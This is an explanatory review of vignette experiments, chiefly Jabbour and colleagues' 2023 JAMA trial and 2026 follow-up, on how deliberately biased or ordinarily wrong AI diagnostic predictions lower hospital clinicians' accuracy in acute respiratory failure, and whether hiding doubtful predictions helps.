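# How incorrect AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses in acute-care case vignettes

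## How do researchers measure the effect of wrong AI advice on a diagnosis?

Diagnostic decision support software reads a patient's data and suggests a diagnosis to the clinician. In much of the newer software, a machine learning model makes the suggestion using statistical patterns from earlier patients' records, and some of its suggestions are wrong. The clinician still decides, so a wrong suggestion does harm only when it leads the clinician to misdiagnose a patient he or she would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. Researchers measure how often this happens using clinical vignettes, which are written patient cases, often with laboratory results and a chest radiograph, that clinicians diagnose in a survey. No patient's care depends on the answers, so the researchers can show advice they know is wrong.

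Several of these experiments concern acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot maintain the body's oxygen or clear its carbon dioxide. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed hospital clinicians such cases with predictions from deliberately biased models. The same group later ran a similar study with a model's ordinary mistakes.

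### Why the cause of respiratory failure is hard to find

More than three million hospital patients in the United States develop acute respiratory failure each year. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) lists pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) among the most common causes. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can back up into the lungs. COPD is a lasting narrowing of the airways that can flare up within days. All three can leave a patient breathless and short of oxygen, but the standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys shed fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

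The usual tests often don't show why a patient is short of breath. A chest radiograph can be hard to interpret, and so can the blood level of brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Diagnosis is harder still in older patients, because heart failure can cause wheezing, which suggests an airway disease, and pneumonia can occur without signs of infection. In *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006) studied 514 patients aged 65 or over who came to a Paris emergency department short of breath. Nearly half had several causes at once. A patient with both pneumonia and heart failure needs antibiotics and diuretics, so a physician who stops at the first plausible diagnosis may leave the other condition untreated.

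The emergency physicians in Paris missed a diagnosis in 20 percent of the patients and gave an inappropriate first treatment to 32 percent. Of the patients treated inappropriately, 25 percent died in hospital, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The study was observational, and harder cases may be more likely both to be mistreated and to end in death. However, the association remained after Ray and colleagues adjusted for several markers of severity.

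More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,385 patients whom emergency physicians in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia. The discharge diagnosis confirmed pneumonia in 663, about half. Of the others, 150 had a cardiac condition and 78 had a flare-up of an existing lung disease such as COPD. Body temperature and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, were somewhat higher in true pneumonia, but even together they distinguished the groups poorly. The study relied on the discharge diagnosis alone and took place in a transplant centre, where many patients have unusual presentations. Estimates vary with the definition of misdiagnosis. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a study of 17,290 patients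 treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals, found a rate of 12 percent.

Acute heart failure and flare-ups of COPD, like pneumonia, can be confused with other conditions. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis* (Heyman, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the emergency diagnosis agreed with the discharge summary in 54 to 88 percent of patients with acute heart failure and in 56 to 67 percent of those with a COPD flare-up. Clinicians have good reason to want help with such patients, but they can seldom rule out a wrong suggestion quickly.

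### From a patient's record to a scored answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, describe in unusual detail how they built a vignette study. They began with 121 consecutive patients treated for acute respiratory failure at one academic hospital in 2017 and chose 45 with a representative mix of illnesses and diagnostic difficulty. A physician on the team shortened each patient's history and physical examination, then added the chest radiograph and laboratory results. Fifteen internists who took no further part in the study tested the drafts, and the team revised the cases until the testers agreed that each had enough information for a diagnosis.

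To score the answers, researchers need a reference diagnosis, which the study counts as correct. At least four physicians independently read each patient's record and rated pneumonia, heart failure and COPD as causes on a scale from 1 (likely) to 4 (unlikely). The researchers averaged the ratings for each condition and used the midpoint, 2.5, as the cut-off. For example, ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 4 for pneumonia would average 2.25, so the patient would count as having pneumonia even though one physician rated it unlikely.

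Reviewers often disagree in this way. In the larger set of 1,618 patients that Jabbour and colleagues assembled in 2021, pairs of reviewers agreed on pneumonia 78 percent of the time, although they could see the whole hospital stay, including how the patient had responded to treatment. Chance accounts for part of that agreement, since two reviewers who each assigned the diagnosis at random to 31 percent of patients, its actual share, would still agree on about 57 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for pneumonia, 0.48 for heart failure and 0.56 for COPD, all moderate values. A "wrong" answer in these studies is therefore one that differs from the panel's average, and in some cases a competent physician would defend it.

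The 2026 study included 259 clinicians, nearly all of them hospitalists, who care for patients admitted to hospital. About a quarter were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. For each case, participants rated how likely each of the three conditions was to be contributing, on a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as the line between absent and present, and then chose treatments. The model's predictions appeared on the same scale. Because COPD is much rarer than pneumonia, a single cut-off on the model's raw output would not have suited both, so the researchers set a separate cut-off for each condition, at which the model flagged about as many patients as actually had it. They then rescaled the scores so that each cut-off fell at 50.

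Each case yields three yes-or-no decisions, and accuracy is the share of these decisions that match the reference diagnosis. In the 2021 patient set, each condition was absent far more often than present, so a rater who always answered "absent" would have been right on 79 percent of the decisions while missing every condition that was present. Measuring performance therefore also requires the false positive rate, which is the share of absent conditions that clinicians diagnose or treat, and the false negative rate, which is the share of present conditions that they miss.

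Each clinician saw nine of the 45 cases. The first three came without AI and were used to measure baseline accuracy, the share of decisions that clinicians get right unaided. The 2023 trial used two cases for this. The other six cases came with AI and appeared in random order, and three of them contained at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. Clinicians were also randomly assigned to different versions of the AI, so that the groups would differ in skill or experience only by chance.

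Every clinician worked alone first and then with AI, so differences between clinicians don't distort the comparison with the baseline, but practice or fatigue over a survey of about 20 minutes could still shift the later answers a little. The cases also have to match, because a model may well make errors on patients whom clinicians also find hard to diagnose, and a baseline taken from easier patients would exaggerate the harm. Jabbour and colleagues therefore compared answers with and without AI on the same set of patients and conditions.

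A clinician who makes 27 decisions does not supply 27 independent pieces of evidence. Someone careful will tend to be right throughout, and a confusing patient will trip up almost everybody. Researchers handle this with a mixed-effects model, which in outline splits each answer into parts:

chance of a right answer = general level + effect of the advice + clinician + patient + condition

Researchers want to estimate the effect of the advice. The last three terms account for the clinician's skill and the difficulty of the patient and the condition. Without them, the calculation would treat repeated answers as independent, and the margins of error would usually be too narrow. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with chest radiographs, used a logistic version, which replaces the chance *p* on the left with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) so that the predicted chance always stays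 between 0 and 1.

### Where the wrong advice comes from

Researchers have obtained wrong advice by building a biased model, collecting errors from an ordinary model, or writing the advice themselves. The method they choose affects how their results can be interpreted.

A systematically biased model errs in the same direction for a whole group of patients. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the 2023 trial, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Models can also acquire such biases by accident. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may treat being female as a sign of low risk. When researchers introduce a bias deliberately, they know the rule behind each error and can test whether clinicians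 detect it. This design cannot show how often models in use are that strongly biased.

For the 2026 study, Jabbour and colleagues instead took a model trained to be accurate and checked its 135 predictions (three for each of the 45 patients) against the reference diagnoses. They identified 28 as potentially harmful (14 for pneumonia, eight for heart failure and six for COPD). About three of the 28 were correct. The researchers included these on purpose because no method of spotting errors would be perfect, but they slightly dilute any measured harm. A smaller Japanese trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, used the same approach with written cases. The AI's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in eight of the 16 cases. Eleven physicians worked with the list and eleven without it, too few to rule out that one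 group was already better at diagnosis.

These errors are useful because a model actually made them, but researchers cannot choose them, and a good model may produce only a few.

Researchers can have people write the wrong advice instead of using a working AI model. In the radiograph experiment, human experts wrote all the advice, right and wrong, and Gaube and colleagues labelled some of it as the output of an AI system. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar set-up for mammograms, in which radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to establish the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Writing the advice gives researchers full control over how many errors there are and where they fall. But someone has to judge what a believable error looks like, because physicians easily reject errors that are too crude and may be misled more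 by overly clever ones than by a real model's.

### Loss against baseline and the right-wrong gap

Suppose that clinicians make 100 decisions in each of three situations. They are right on 70 when they work alone, on 60 when they see wrong advice and on 80 when they see right advice. Two measures follow:

- Loss against baseline: accuracy alone minus accuracy with wrong advice, 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points.
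- Right-wrong gap: accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice, 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

The gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice is 20 points, twice the loss from wrong advice, because it also includes the 10-point benefit of right advice. If the clinicians had been right on only 60 decisions without advice, the gap would still be 20 points, but the loss would be zero. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy without advice to determine the loss. Gaube and colleagues gave each physician six cases with right advice, two with wrong advice and none without advice, so their design can measure the gap but not the loss.

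Percentage points also differ from percent. A fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 percent is a drop of 10 percentage points, or about 14 percent. The same change raises the error rate from 30 to 40 percent, an increase of 33 percent. Comparing one study's percent with another's percentage points can therefore suggest a difference that does not exist. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software alerts for drug orders, reports that incorrect support increased prescribing errors by 86.6 percent. Converting that increase to percentage points requires the error rate of the participants who worked without support.

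### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition. In acute respiratory failure, giving unnecessary antibiotics after a high pneumonia score would be a commission error, and withholding needed diuretics after a low heart failure score would be an omission error.

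Some researchers try to measure automation bias more directly than through lost accuracy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, measured how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment that participants had already made on their own. The rate was 7 percent. This method detects individual changes of mind, but participants must commit to an assessment before they see the advice, which may make them harder to sway. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, expresses automation bias as a ratio, where values above 1 mean that the AI draws clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. The ratio was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years of experience. Neither the rate nor the ratio can be converted into a loss of accuracy in percentage points without the underlying counts.

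## How much did a deliberately biased model lower hospital clinicians' accuracy?

In a JAMA trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in December 2023, predictions from deliberately biased models lowered hospital clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0 percent. The baseline came from the first cases, which the clinicians diagnosed without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points. It is harder to tell how often a single wrong prediction misled a clinician, because each case came with three predictions and the biased models distorted only one of them.

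### The clinicians and their nine cases

Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers surveyed hospitalist physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. All treated patients with acute respiratory failure, and the researchers excluded anyone who worked only in outpatient clinics. The results come from the 457 clinicians who completed at least one case. A news article, AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, gives the number as 572, which may include people who didn't finish a case.

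The participants were young, with a median age of 34 and half of them between 31 and 39. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital clinicians, the researchers listed this as a limitation of the study. If inexperience makes clinicians easier to sway, as the study of ear infections suggests, an older group might have lost less accuracy.

Each clinician received nine cases in a set order. The first two came without AI and served as the baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The ninth included a clinical consultation by a hypothetical colleague instead. As in the follow-up study, the clinicians rated pneumonia, heart failure and COPD separately and then chose treatments. The main results concern the diagnoses, and the researchers registered treatment accuracy as a secondary outcome.

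The model gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of model had produced the scores, so clinicians could detect a biased score only from the case itself. The gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 points are for the 231 of the 457 clinicians who saw only the scores. The other 226 also saw heat maps, which did not significantly reduce the loss.

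### Three models that over-diagnose

The trial used three biased models, and Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, describes the rule for each. One always predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Another always predicted a high likelihood of heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third predicted COPD whenever the patient's chest radiograph had been through a pre-processing filter, software that alters an image before a model processes it.

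All three rules imitate what computer scientists call a shortcut, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany a disease in its training data. A model that reads radiographs can easily use age as a shortcut because the images contain clues to it. Malcom and Smith give the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia. The filter represents a different shortcut. Radiographs from different machines and hospitals can look slightly different, and a model trained on a mixture of them may learn to associate a certain look with the disease that was most common where those images came from. A clinician is unlikely to guess that rule from the patient's history.

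Each clinician saw only one of the three biases. The researchers divided the clinicians into six groups, two for each bias, one with heat maps and one without. If the groups were equal in size, about 77 clinicians saw each bias without heat maps, each in three cases. The overall loss in accuracy is an average over the three models, and their individual effects could differ widely. The researchers also registered accuracy for each diagnosis as a secondary outcome, but with so few clinicians per bias, only a large difference between the models would be clear.

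In the biased cases, the scores for the other two conditions came from the standard model. For example, if an 84-year-old were breathless because of heart failure alone, the standard model might correctly give heart failure a high score and COPD a low one, while the biased model would give pneumonia a high score because of the patient's age. The two correct scores could make the false one more believable. Because a patient can have both heart failure and pneumonia, the clinician could accept the false diagnosis without rejecting the correct one. The patient would then probably receive the right diuretics but also unnecessary antibiotics.

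The biased model was still right about patients over 80 who did have pneumonia, though for a bad reason. In the same group's 2021 patient set, 31 percent of patients had pneumonia. If the share among the trial's oldest patients was similar, the pneumonia rule would have been wrong for about seven in ten of them. The trial therefore measured the effect of a biased model, which is somewhat milder than the effect of advice that is always wrong.

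The three biased models over-diagnosed heart failure, pneumonia or COPD, although the registration describes them as biased "against" these conditions, which could suggest that they missed them. Such models can push clinicians towards false positives but hardly ever towards missed diagnoses. Consistent with this, according to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy came mainly from a fall in specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly judge to be absent. This means the clinicians diagnosed more conditions that the patients did not have.

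This limits what the trial can show about a model that underestimates heart disease in women, which is the example in both Malcom and Smith and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). None of the three models in the trial erred toward underestimation. Clinicians may respond differently to false reassurance than to a false alarm. A low score gives them no finding to check, but they may be reluctant to rule out a dangerous condition based on a model's score alone.

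### The gain and the loss

The table shows baseline accuracy and the accuracy of clinicians who saw scores without heat maps. The accuracy figure for each of the two models is the baseline plus the reported change.

| Cases | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 73.0% | none | 68.3% to 77.8% (accuracy) |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 points (change) |
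| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 points (change) |

A 95 percent confidence interval is roughly the range of values that are plausible given the data. Neither interval for the change includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain or the loss. The gain could be very small, but the smallest plausible loss is over seven points. Clinicians were wrong on 27.0 percent of their ratings without AI and 38.3 percent with the biased models, a relative increase of about 42 percent.

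The published interval for the baseline spans nearly ten points because repeated ratings by the same clinician or of the same patient are not independent. If all 457 clinicians had rated three conditions in both opening cases, they would have produced 2,742 ratings. That many independent ratings would give an interval of little more than three points.

The effects of the standard and biased models differ by 14.2 points. This only approximates the difference between the effects of correct and incorrect advice, because the standard model also made mistakes. Malcom and Smith describe its predictions as reasonably accurate. Its 2.9-point gain is the net effect of good predictions that helped and bad ones that did some harm. If all its advice had been correct, both the gain and the 14.2-point difference would presumably have been larger.

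The loss from the biased models was almost four times the gain from the standard one, but a hospital that considers buying such software also needs to know how often each would occur. If a share *f* of patients receives biased predictions and the rest receive standard ones, the average change in accuracy is

2.9 × (1 − *f*) − 11.3 × *f*

This is zero when *f* is 2.9/14.2, or about 20 percent. On the trial's central estimates, software that was biased for fewer than one patient in five would still improve accuracy on average. The break-even share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percent, with the smallest gain and largest loss, to 42 percent, with the largest gain and smallest loss. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. Average accuracy can improve while one group of patients does worse, which is the usual objection to a biased model. If the model misjudges everyone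 over 80, for example, it harms older patients while younger ones benefit.

In the trial, half of the cases with AI included a biased prediction, and this high proportion may have affected how much accuracy fell. Clinicians who see a doubtful score in every second case have more reason to become wary than those who see one a month. Clinicians used to relying on a usually sound tool might check its rare errors less carefully than the participants did.

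### Which answers make up the 11.3 points

Clinicians made three ratings in each biased case, and the model distorted the score for only one. The 11.3-point drop measures the effect of the bias directly if it covers only that rating. If it is an average over all three, accuracy on the affected rating must have fallen by much more.

The registered definition suggests that accuracy in the biased cases was averaged over all three diagnoses. MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the registration, defines accuracy as the number of correct assessments divided by the total, with three assessments for each case, and makes no exception for biased cases. An average loss of 11.3 points over three ratings is a total of about 34 points, or one additional wrong rating for every three patients. If the two standard scores neither helped nor hurt, the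 biased diagnosis accounted for all 34 points. If those two scores each brought the usual gain of 2.9 points, accuracy on the biased diagnosis fell by nearly 40 points.

Losses of that size would mean that clinicians accepted the biased scores very often. Suppose baseline accuracy on the affected diagnosis was also 73 percent and 31 percent of the patients concerned had the condition. A clinician who always agreed with the model would then be right 31 percent of the time, a loss of 42 points, so a loss of 34 to 40 points would mean that clinicians nearly always agreed with it. If few of these patients had the condition, however, the same loss would require much less agreement.

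The group's later study gives some reason to doubt that the JAMA trial's result was an average over three ratings. Jabbour and colleagues analysed only the conditions for which the model had made a potentially harmful prediction, leaving out the sound scores in the same case, and found a loss of about the same size as in the JAMA trial. An average over three ratings could have shown a similar loss if clinicians found the deliberately biased scores far more persuasive than an ordinary model's mistakes, but it is simpler to suppose that both studies measured the same thing. The registration's wording still supports the average, and neither piece of evidence is conclusive.

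On both readings, 11.3 points probably underestimates the harm from a wrong prediction. If the figure is an average over three ratings, the two with standard scores dilute that harm. If it covers the biased rating alone, it still includes patients who really had the condition, for whom the biased score was correct and could only have helped.

### What the fixed order does to the comparison

Every clinician diagnosed two cases alone before seeing any AI, so no habit or suspicion picked up from the model could affect the baseline. If the AI cases had come first, a clinician who had just seen three very old patients flagged for pneumonia might have looked for pneumonia in the next one too. But because the AI cases always came later in the survey, practice could have made the standard model look better and the biased models less harmful than they were, and fatigue could have done the opposite.

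The standard and biased cases came in the same block of six, so a steady drift in accuracy would shift both results in the same direction. Suppose fatigue had lowered clinicians' accuracy by three points by the time they reached the AI cases. The biased models would then have lowered accuracy by 8.3 points instead of 11.3, and the standard model would have raised it by 5.9 points instead of 2.9. The difference between the two would still be 14.2 points, provided that neither kind of case tended to come later in the block. Fatigue could explain the entire loss only if it had lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the standard model would then have had to raise accuracy by 14.2 points. Nothing else in the trial suggests that the model was that helpful or the survey that tiring. The follow-up study also put its unaided cases first, so its similar result cannot rule out drift.

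Differences between patients could also affect the comparison. The age rule can distort predictions only for patients who are 80 or older. These patients are hard to diagnose, so if the biased cases included more of them than the baseline cases did, that would account for part of the lower accuracy. The researchers assigned cases at random, and a mixed-effects model can remove the difference as long as the same patients also appeared without the biased score. The COPD model was less susceptible to this problem because a filter can be applied to any patient's radiograph.

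The consultation case has a similar problem. Comparing a model's influence with a colleague's would help show whether clinicians defer to machines in particular or to advice in general, but each clinician saw only one consultation case, and it always came last. By then they had practised on eight patients and seen three biased predictions, which could have made them more receptive to human advice or more suspicious of all advice.

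The researchers registered the trial on 17 October 2023, more than eight months after the survey had closed, so the registration cannot rule out that they chose their outcome to fit the results. That risk seems small for the main finding. The share of correct diagnoses is the obvious thing to measure, and the registration still includes a hypothesis that the results did not support, that explanations would help clinicians recover some of their accuracy. The risk is greater for finer choices, such as which of the three ratings to count in a biased case. The researchers registered their follow-up study before collecting any data.

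## Do a model's own errors do as much harm, and does hiding them help?

Few hospitals would knowingly install the biased models that lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points in the JAMA trial, but an ordinary model's mistakes did about as much harm in the group's follow-up, first posted in August 2025. Accuracy fell from 63 percent without AI to 53 percent with wrong predictions. When the software hid those predictions and displayed a notice that the judgment was left to the clinician, accuracy was 62 percent. Treatment decisions recovered less well, because clinicians who saw such a notice left more patients without a drug they needed than clinicians working alone did.

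Jabbour and colleagues have since revised and retitled the paper, and the estimates changed slightly. The three diagnostic figures in the first version were 66, 56 and 64 percent, so the loss was also ten percentage points in that version.

### Ten points lost to ordinary mistakes

The 259 clinicians worked in nine US states and had a median of five years in practice. The researchers randomly assigned 125 to see every prediction and 134 to have some predictions hidden. They excluded another 13 respondents who had finished the survey suspiciously fast at an odd hour and did not answer a request to confirm their medical training.

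The main results concern the 28 of the model's 135 predictions that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. Nearly all 28 were wrong. They involved 23 of the 45 patients, so in most of these cases the model's score was badly wrong for one condition and more reliable for the other two. Jabbour and colleagues compared answers about the condition with the wrong score among clinicians who had no AI, clinicians who saw the score and clinicians who saw a notice instead.

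Unlike the biased models, this one erred in both directions, giving nearly equal numbers of false alarms and false reassurances. According to the first version, always giving the more common answer would have been right on 53.5 percent of these items. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions were right no more often.

Even so, they did not follow the software blindly. A clinician who always agreed with it would have been right on about three items in 28, or 11 percent, a loss of 52 points from 63 percent. The actual loss was about a fifth of that.

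Clinicians also found the 28 questions that the model got wrong harder than the other 107. Working alone, they were right on 63 percent of the 28 and 80 percent of the rest. Comparing the 53 percent with their unaided accuracy on all 135 questions, about 76 percent, would have made the harm look more than twice as large.

The estimates are less precise than you would expect from the number of clinicians, because all the ratings concern the same 28 items. If patients came up equally often, each of the three situations produced between 450 and 500 ratings. In the first version, the 95 percent confidence interval was 56 to 75 percent for clinicians alone and 46 to 66 percent with wrong predictions. The fall was statistically significant even though the intervals overlap, because much of the uncertainty is about how hard these items are, which affects both figures alike and largely cancels out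 of the difference. Because of a flaw in the survey, some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it, but the results held when the researchers dropped the second answer.

### The assumption behind hiding predictions

In selective prediction, the AI hides the predictions it is likely to get wrong and tells the user that it is deferring. This is meant to give clinicians the benefit of good predictions while sparing them the bad ones. Developers usually estimate this benefit by assuming that clinicians who learn of a deferral will decide exactly as they would have without any AI.

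*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) made such an estimate for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure that clouds both lungs on a radiograph. Nine physicians read up to 414 radiographs each, and a model rated the same images. The researchers combined their answers afterwards, using the model's answer where it was confident and a physician's where it was not. The combination was right on 86.9 percent of the radiographs, compared with 80.8 percent for physicians alone and 84.7 percent for the model alone. But the AI had not passed any of the images to the physicians when they read them. If knowing that the AI has passed on an image changes how physicians read it, the 86.9 percent could be too high or too low.

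Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption. Clinicians in the selective group saw a deferral notice in place of the wrong score, next to the model's scores for the other conditions. Before they could start their first case with AI, they had to correctly answer a question about what a deferral means. The correct answer was that the tool's result might or might not have indicated the condition, and that the clinician should assess it independently.

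The researchers decided what to hide by using an oracle, a procedure that has access to the right answers. Software on a ward has no reference diagnoses, so the study tested how clinicians respond when error detection works very well.

| Result on the 28 items | Clinician alone | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
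| Absent conditions treated (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions left untreated (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions restored nine of the ten points lost in diagnosis but only five of the 12 lost in treatment, so the verdict on selective prediction depends a good deal on which outcome is used. The researchers preregistered diagnosis as the primary outcome, but the main text of the revised paper reports treatment. There is a fair reason to emphasise treatment, since it is closer to what happens to a patient. The treatment results also make wrong predictions look somewhat more harmful and hiding them look less effective, which eases the usual suspicion that researchers who change emphasis after seeing the results have picked the more flattering figure. The preregistered result is in the diagnostic row.

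Treatment may have recovered less because clinicians treat conditions they only suspect. In the first version, clinicians working alone diagnosed 27 percent of the absent conditions but treated 38 percent of them. A clinician who puts the chance of heart failure at 40 out of 100 has not diagnosed it by the study's rule, but may still give a diuretic to a patient struggling to breathe. If a deferral lowers that estimate to 25, the diagnosis is still "absent", but the clinician may no longer give the diuretic.

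### Fewer false alarms, as many missed treatments

Wrong predictions made clinicians treat more conditions that patients did not have, and hiding the predictions almost eliminated this effect. Hiding them did not reduce missed treatments. Among patients who had a condition, clinicians left 31 percent untreated when they worked alone and 42 percent when the AI deferred, an increase that was statistically significant in the first version. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 percent, but chance could explain that rise.

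The comparison between hidden and visible predictions is the more reliable part of this result, because the researchers assigned those two groups at random and both saw their AI cases at the same stage of the survey. With hidden and visible predictions respectively, the rates were 41 and 55 percent for unnecessary treatment, and 42 and 41 percent for missed treatment. The rise above the baseline is less reliable, because it would also appear if clinicians grew more reluctant to prescribe as the survey went on. Clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments when the predictions were correct, which suggests that their reluctance did not grow much, although good advice could have offset such a change. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would show whether reluctance grew.

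Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why a deferral might lead clinicians to miss conditions. One is that clinicians may take it as a sign that the condition is absent, despite having passed the question about its meaning. The results for missed treatments fit this idea well. When the model is wrong about a condition the patient has, it shows a low score, and clinicians missed about as many treatments with no score as with a low one. The inference would have been a bad one, because about half of the conditions behind the 28 predictions were present, compared with about a fifth of all conditions in the group's 2021 patient set. A deferral was therefore a reason to look harder.

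The other suggested reason is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees scores for pneumonia and COPD but none for heart failure may think mostly about those two. If the pneumonia score is high, the clinician could accept pneumonia as the explanation for the breathlessness and stop looking for other causes.

An experiment could separate the effect of the deferral notice from that of the visible scores by hiding all three scores whenever one is unreliable. No other condition would stand out, so if clinicians still missed more than they do alone, the notice would be the likelier cause. Another experiment could show two scores and describe the software as a tool for only those two conditions, without mentioning deferral. If clinicians still missed more, that would suggest the visible scores were the cause. The answers already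 collected could also help, since availability bias should be strongest when one of the visible scores is high.

The first version of the paper included a third possibility, that a deferral makes a case seem harder and pushes clinicians into slower, more analytical reasoning, which some research links to diagnostic error. Clinicians did rate the cases as harder, but the average rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale. If they were reasoning worse, they should also have given more unnecessary treatments, not only missed more necessary ones, but unnecessary treatments stayed at the baseline.

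### Deferral outside medicine

Deferral also changed people's performance in other experiments, but not always in the same direction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people recruited online judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers varied what they told each participant about that. Participants were 58.4 percent accurate when told nothing about the AI and 61.9 percent accurate when told that it had deferred. The researchers suggest that the notice led participants to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

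Those participants answered a single yes-or-no question and saw no scores for other conditions, so availability bias could not arise in that form. This may be why the notice helped them. But they were lay people looking for animals, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the results would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

The wildlife experiment also tested a compromise in which users see both the notice of deferral and the doubtful prediction. Across all conditions, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent. With no notice of deferral, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1, although the set contained equal numbers of both. Photographs that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too, so participants saw the wrong predictions when they were least sure of their own answer. The same overlap appears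 in the clinicians' lower baseline on the 28 items.

The mix of deferred cases can also matter. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest radiographs, where only about 3 percent of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the software deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the collapsed lungs. A clinician who receives the deferred cases would see a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than usual.

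In a separate experiment, 226 people sorted galaxy images that an AI had deferred. Those who received mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than those who received a more even mix. Pesenti and colleagues think that a long run of identical answers made people doubt correct judgments, though this explanation comes from exploratory analyses. The hospital clinicians met only three or four deferrals each, too few to reveal such an effect, but it might appear over months of use.

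### How much a real error detector would hide

Without access to the correct diagnosis, software can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, usually from its own uncertainty. In the radiograph study by Farzaneh and colleagues, the model was uncertain about 20.8 percent of the images and was right on 59.6 percent of those, compared with 84.7 percent of all images. At those rates, it would make about 153 errors in 1,000 radiographs, 84 of them among the 208 uncertain images.

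Hiding every uncertain prediction would remove a little over half of the errors and leave 69 visible. It would also hide 124 correct predictions, so most deferrals would withhold a correct answer. But in the follow-up with hospital clinicians, about nine in ten of the hidden predictions were wrong. Unless better error detectors become available, the recovery from 53 to 62 percent is therefore closer to the most that selective prediction could achieve than to what a hospital should expect. Deferring more often would also give clinicians more chances to overlook a condition for which the software shows no score.

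### When the predictions were right

Seeing the other 107 predictions raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on those items from 80 to 86 percent and their treatment accuracy from 76 to 81 percent. Clinicians made fewer errors of both kinds, although the decline in missed conditions could be due to chance. The model was right on 91 percent of these items, so clinicians sometimes overruled correct advice, and a few wrong predictions remained visible to everybody.

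A gain of six points on 107 predictions and a loss of ten on 28 average out to a gain of just under three points in diagnostic accuracy, close to the 2.9 points that the standard model added in the JAMA trial.

Deferrals did not make clinicians distrust the predictions they could still see. Diagnostic accuracy on the 107 items was also 86 percent in the selective group, and treatment accuracy was 83 percent. Other research suggests that withholding some advice can affect whether people accept the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always advised or sometimes withheld advice. Among the people who rated their own financial skill highest, those with the selective adviser later switched to its recommendation 53.3 percent of the time,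 compared with 38.2 percent for those whose adviser always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower with the selective adviser (68.1 percent, compared with 73.4 percent), though that smaller difference could be due to chance.

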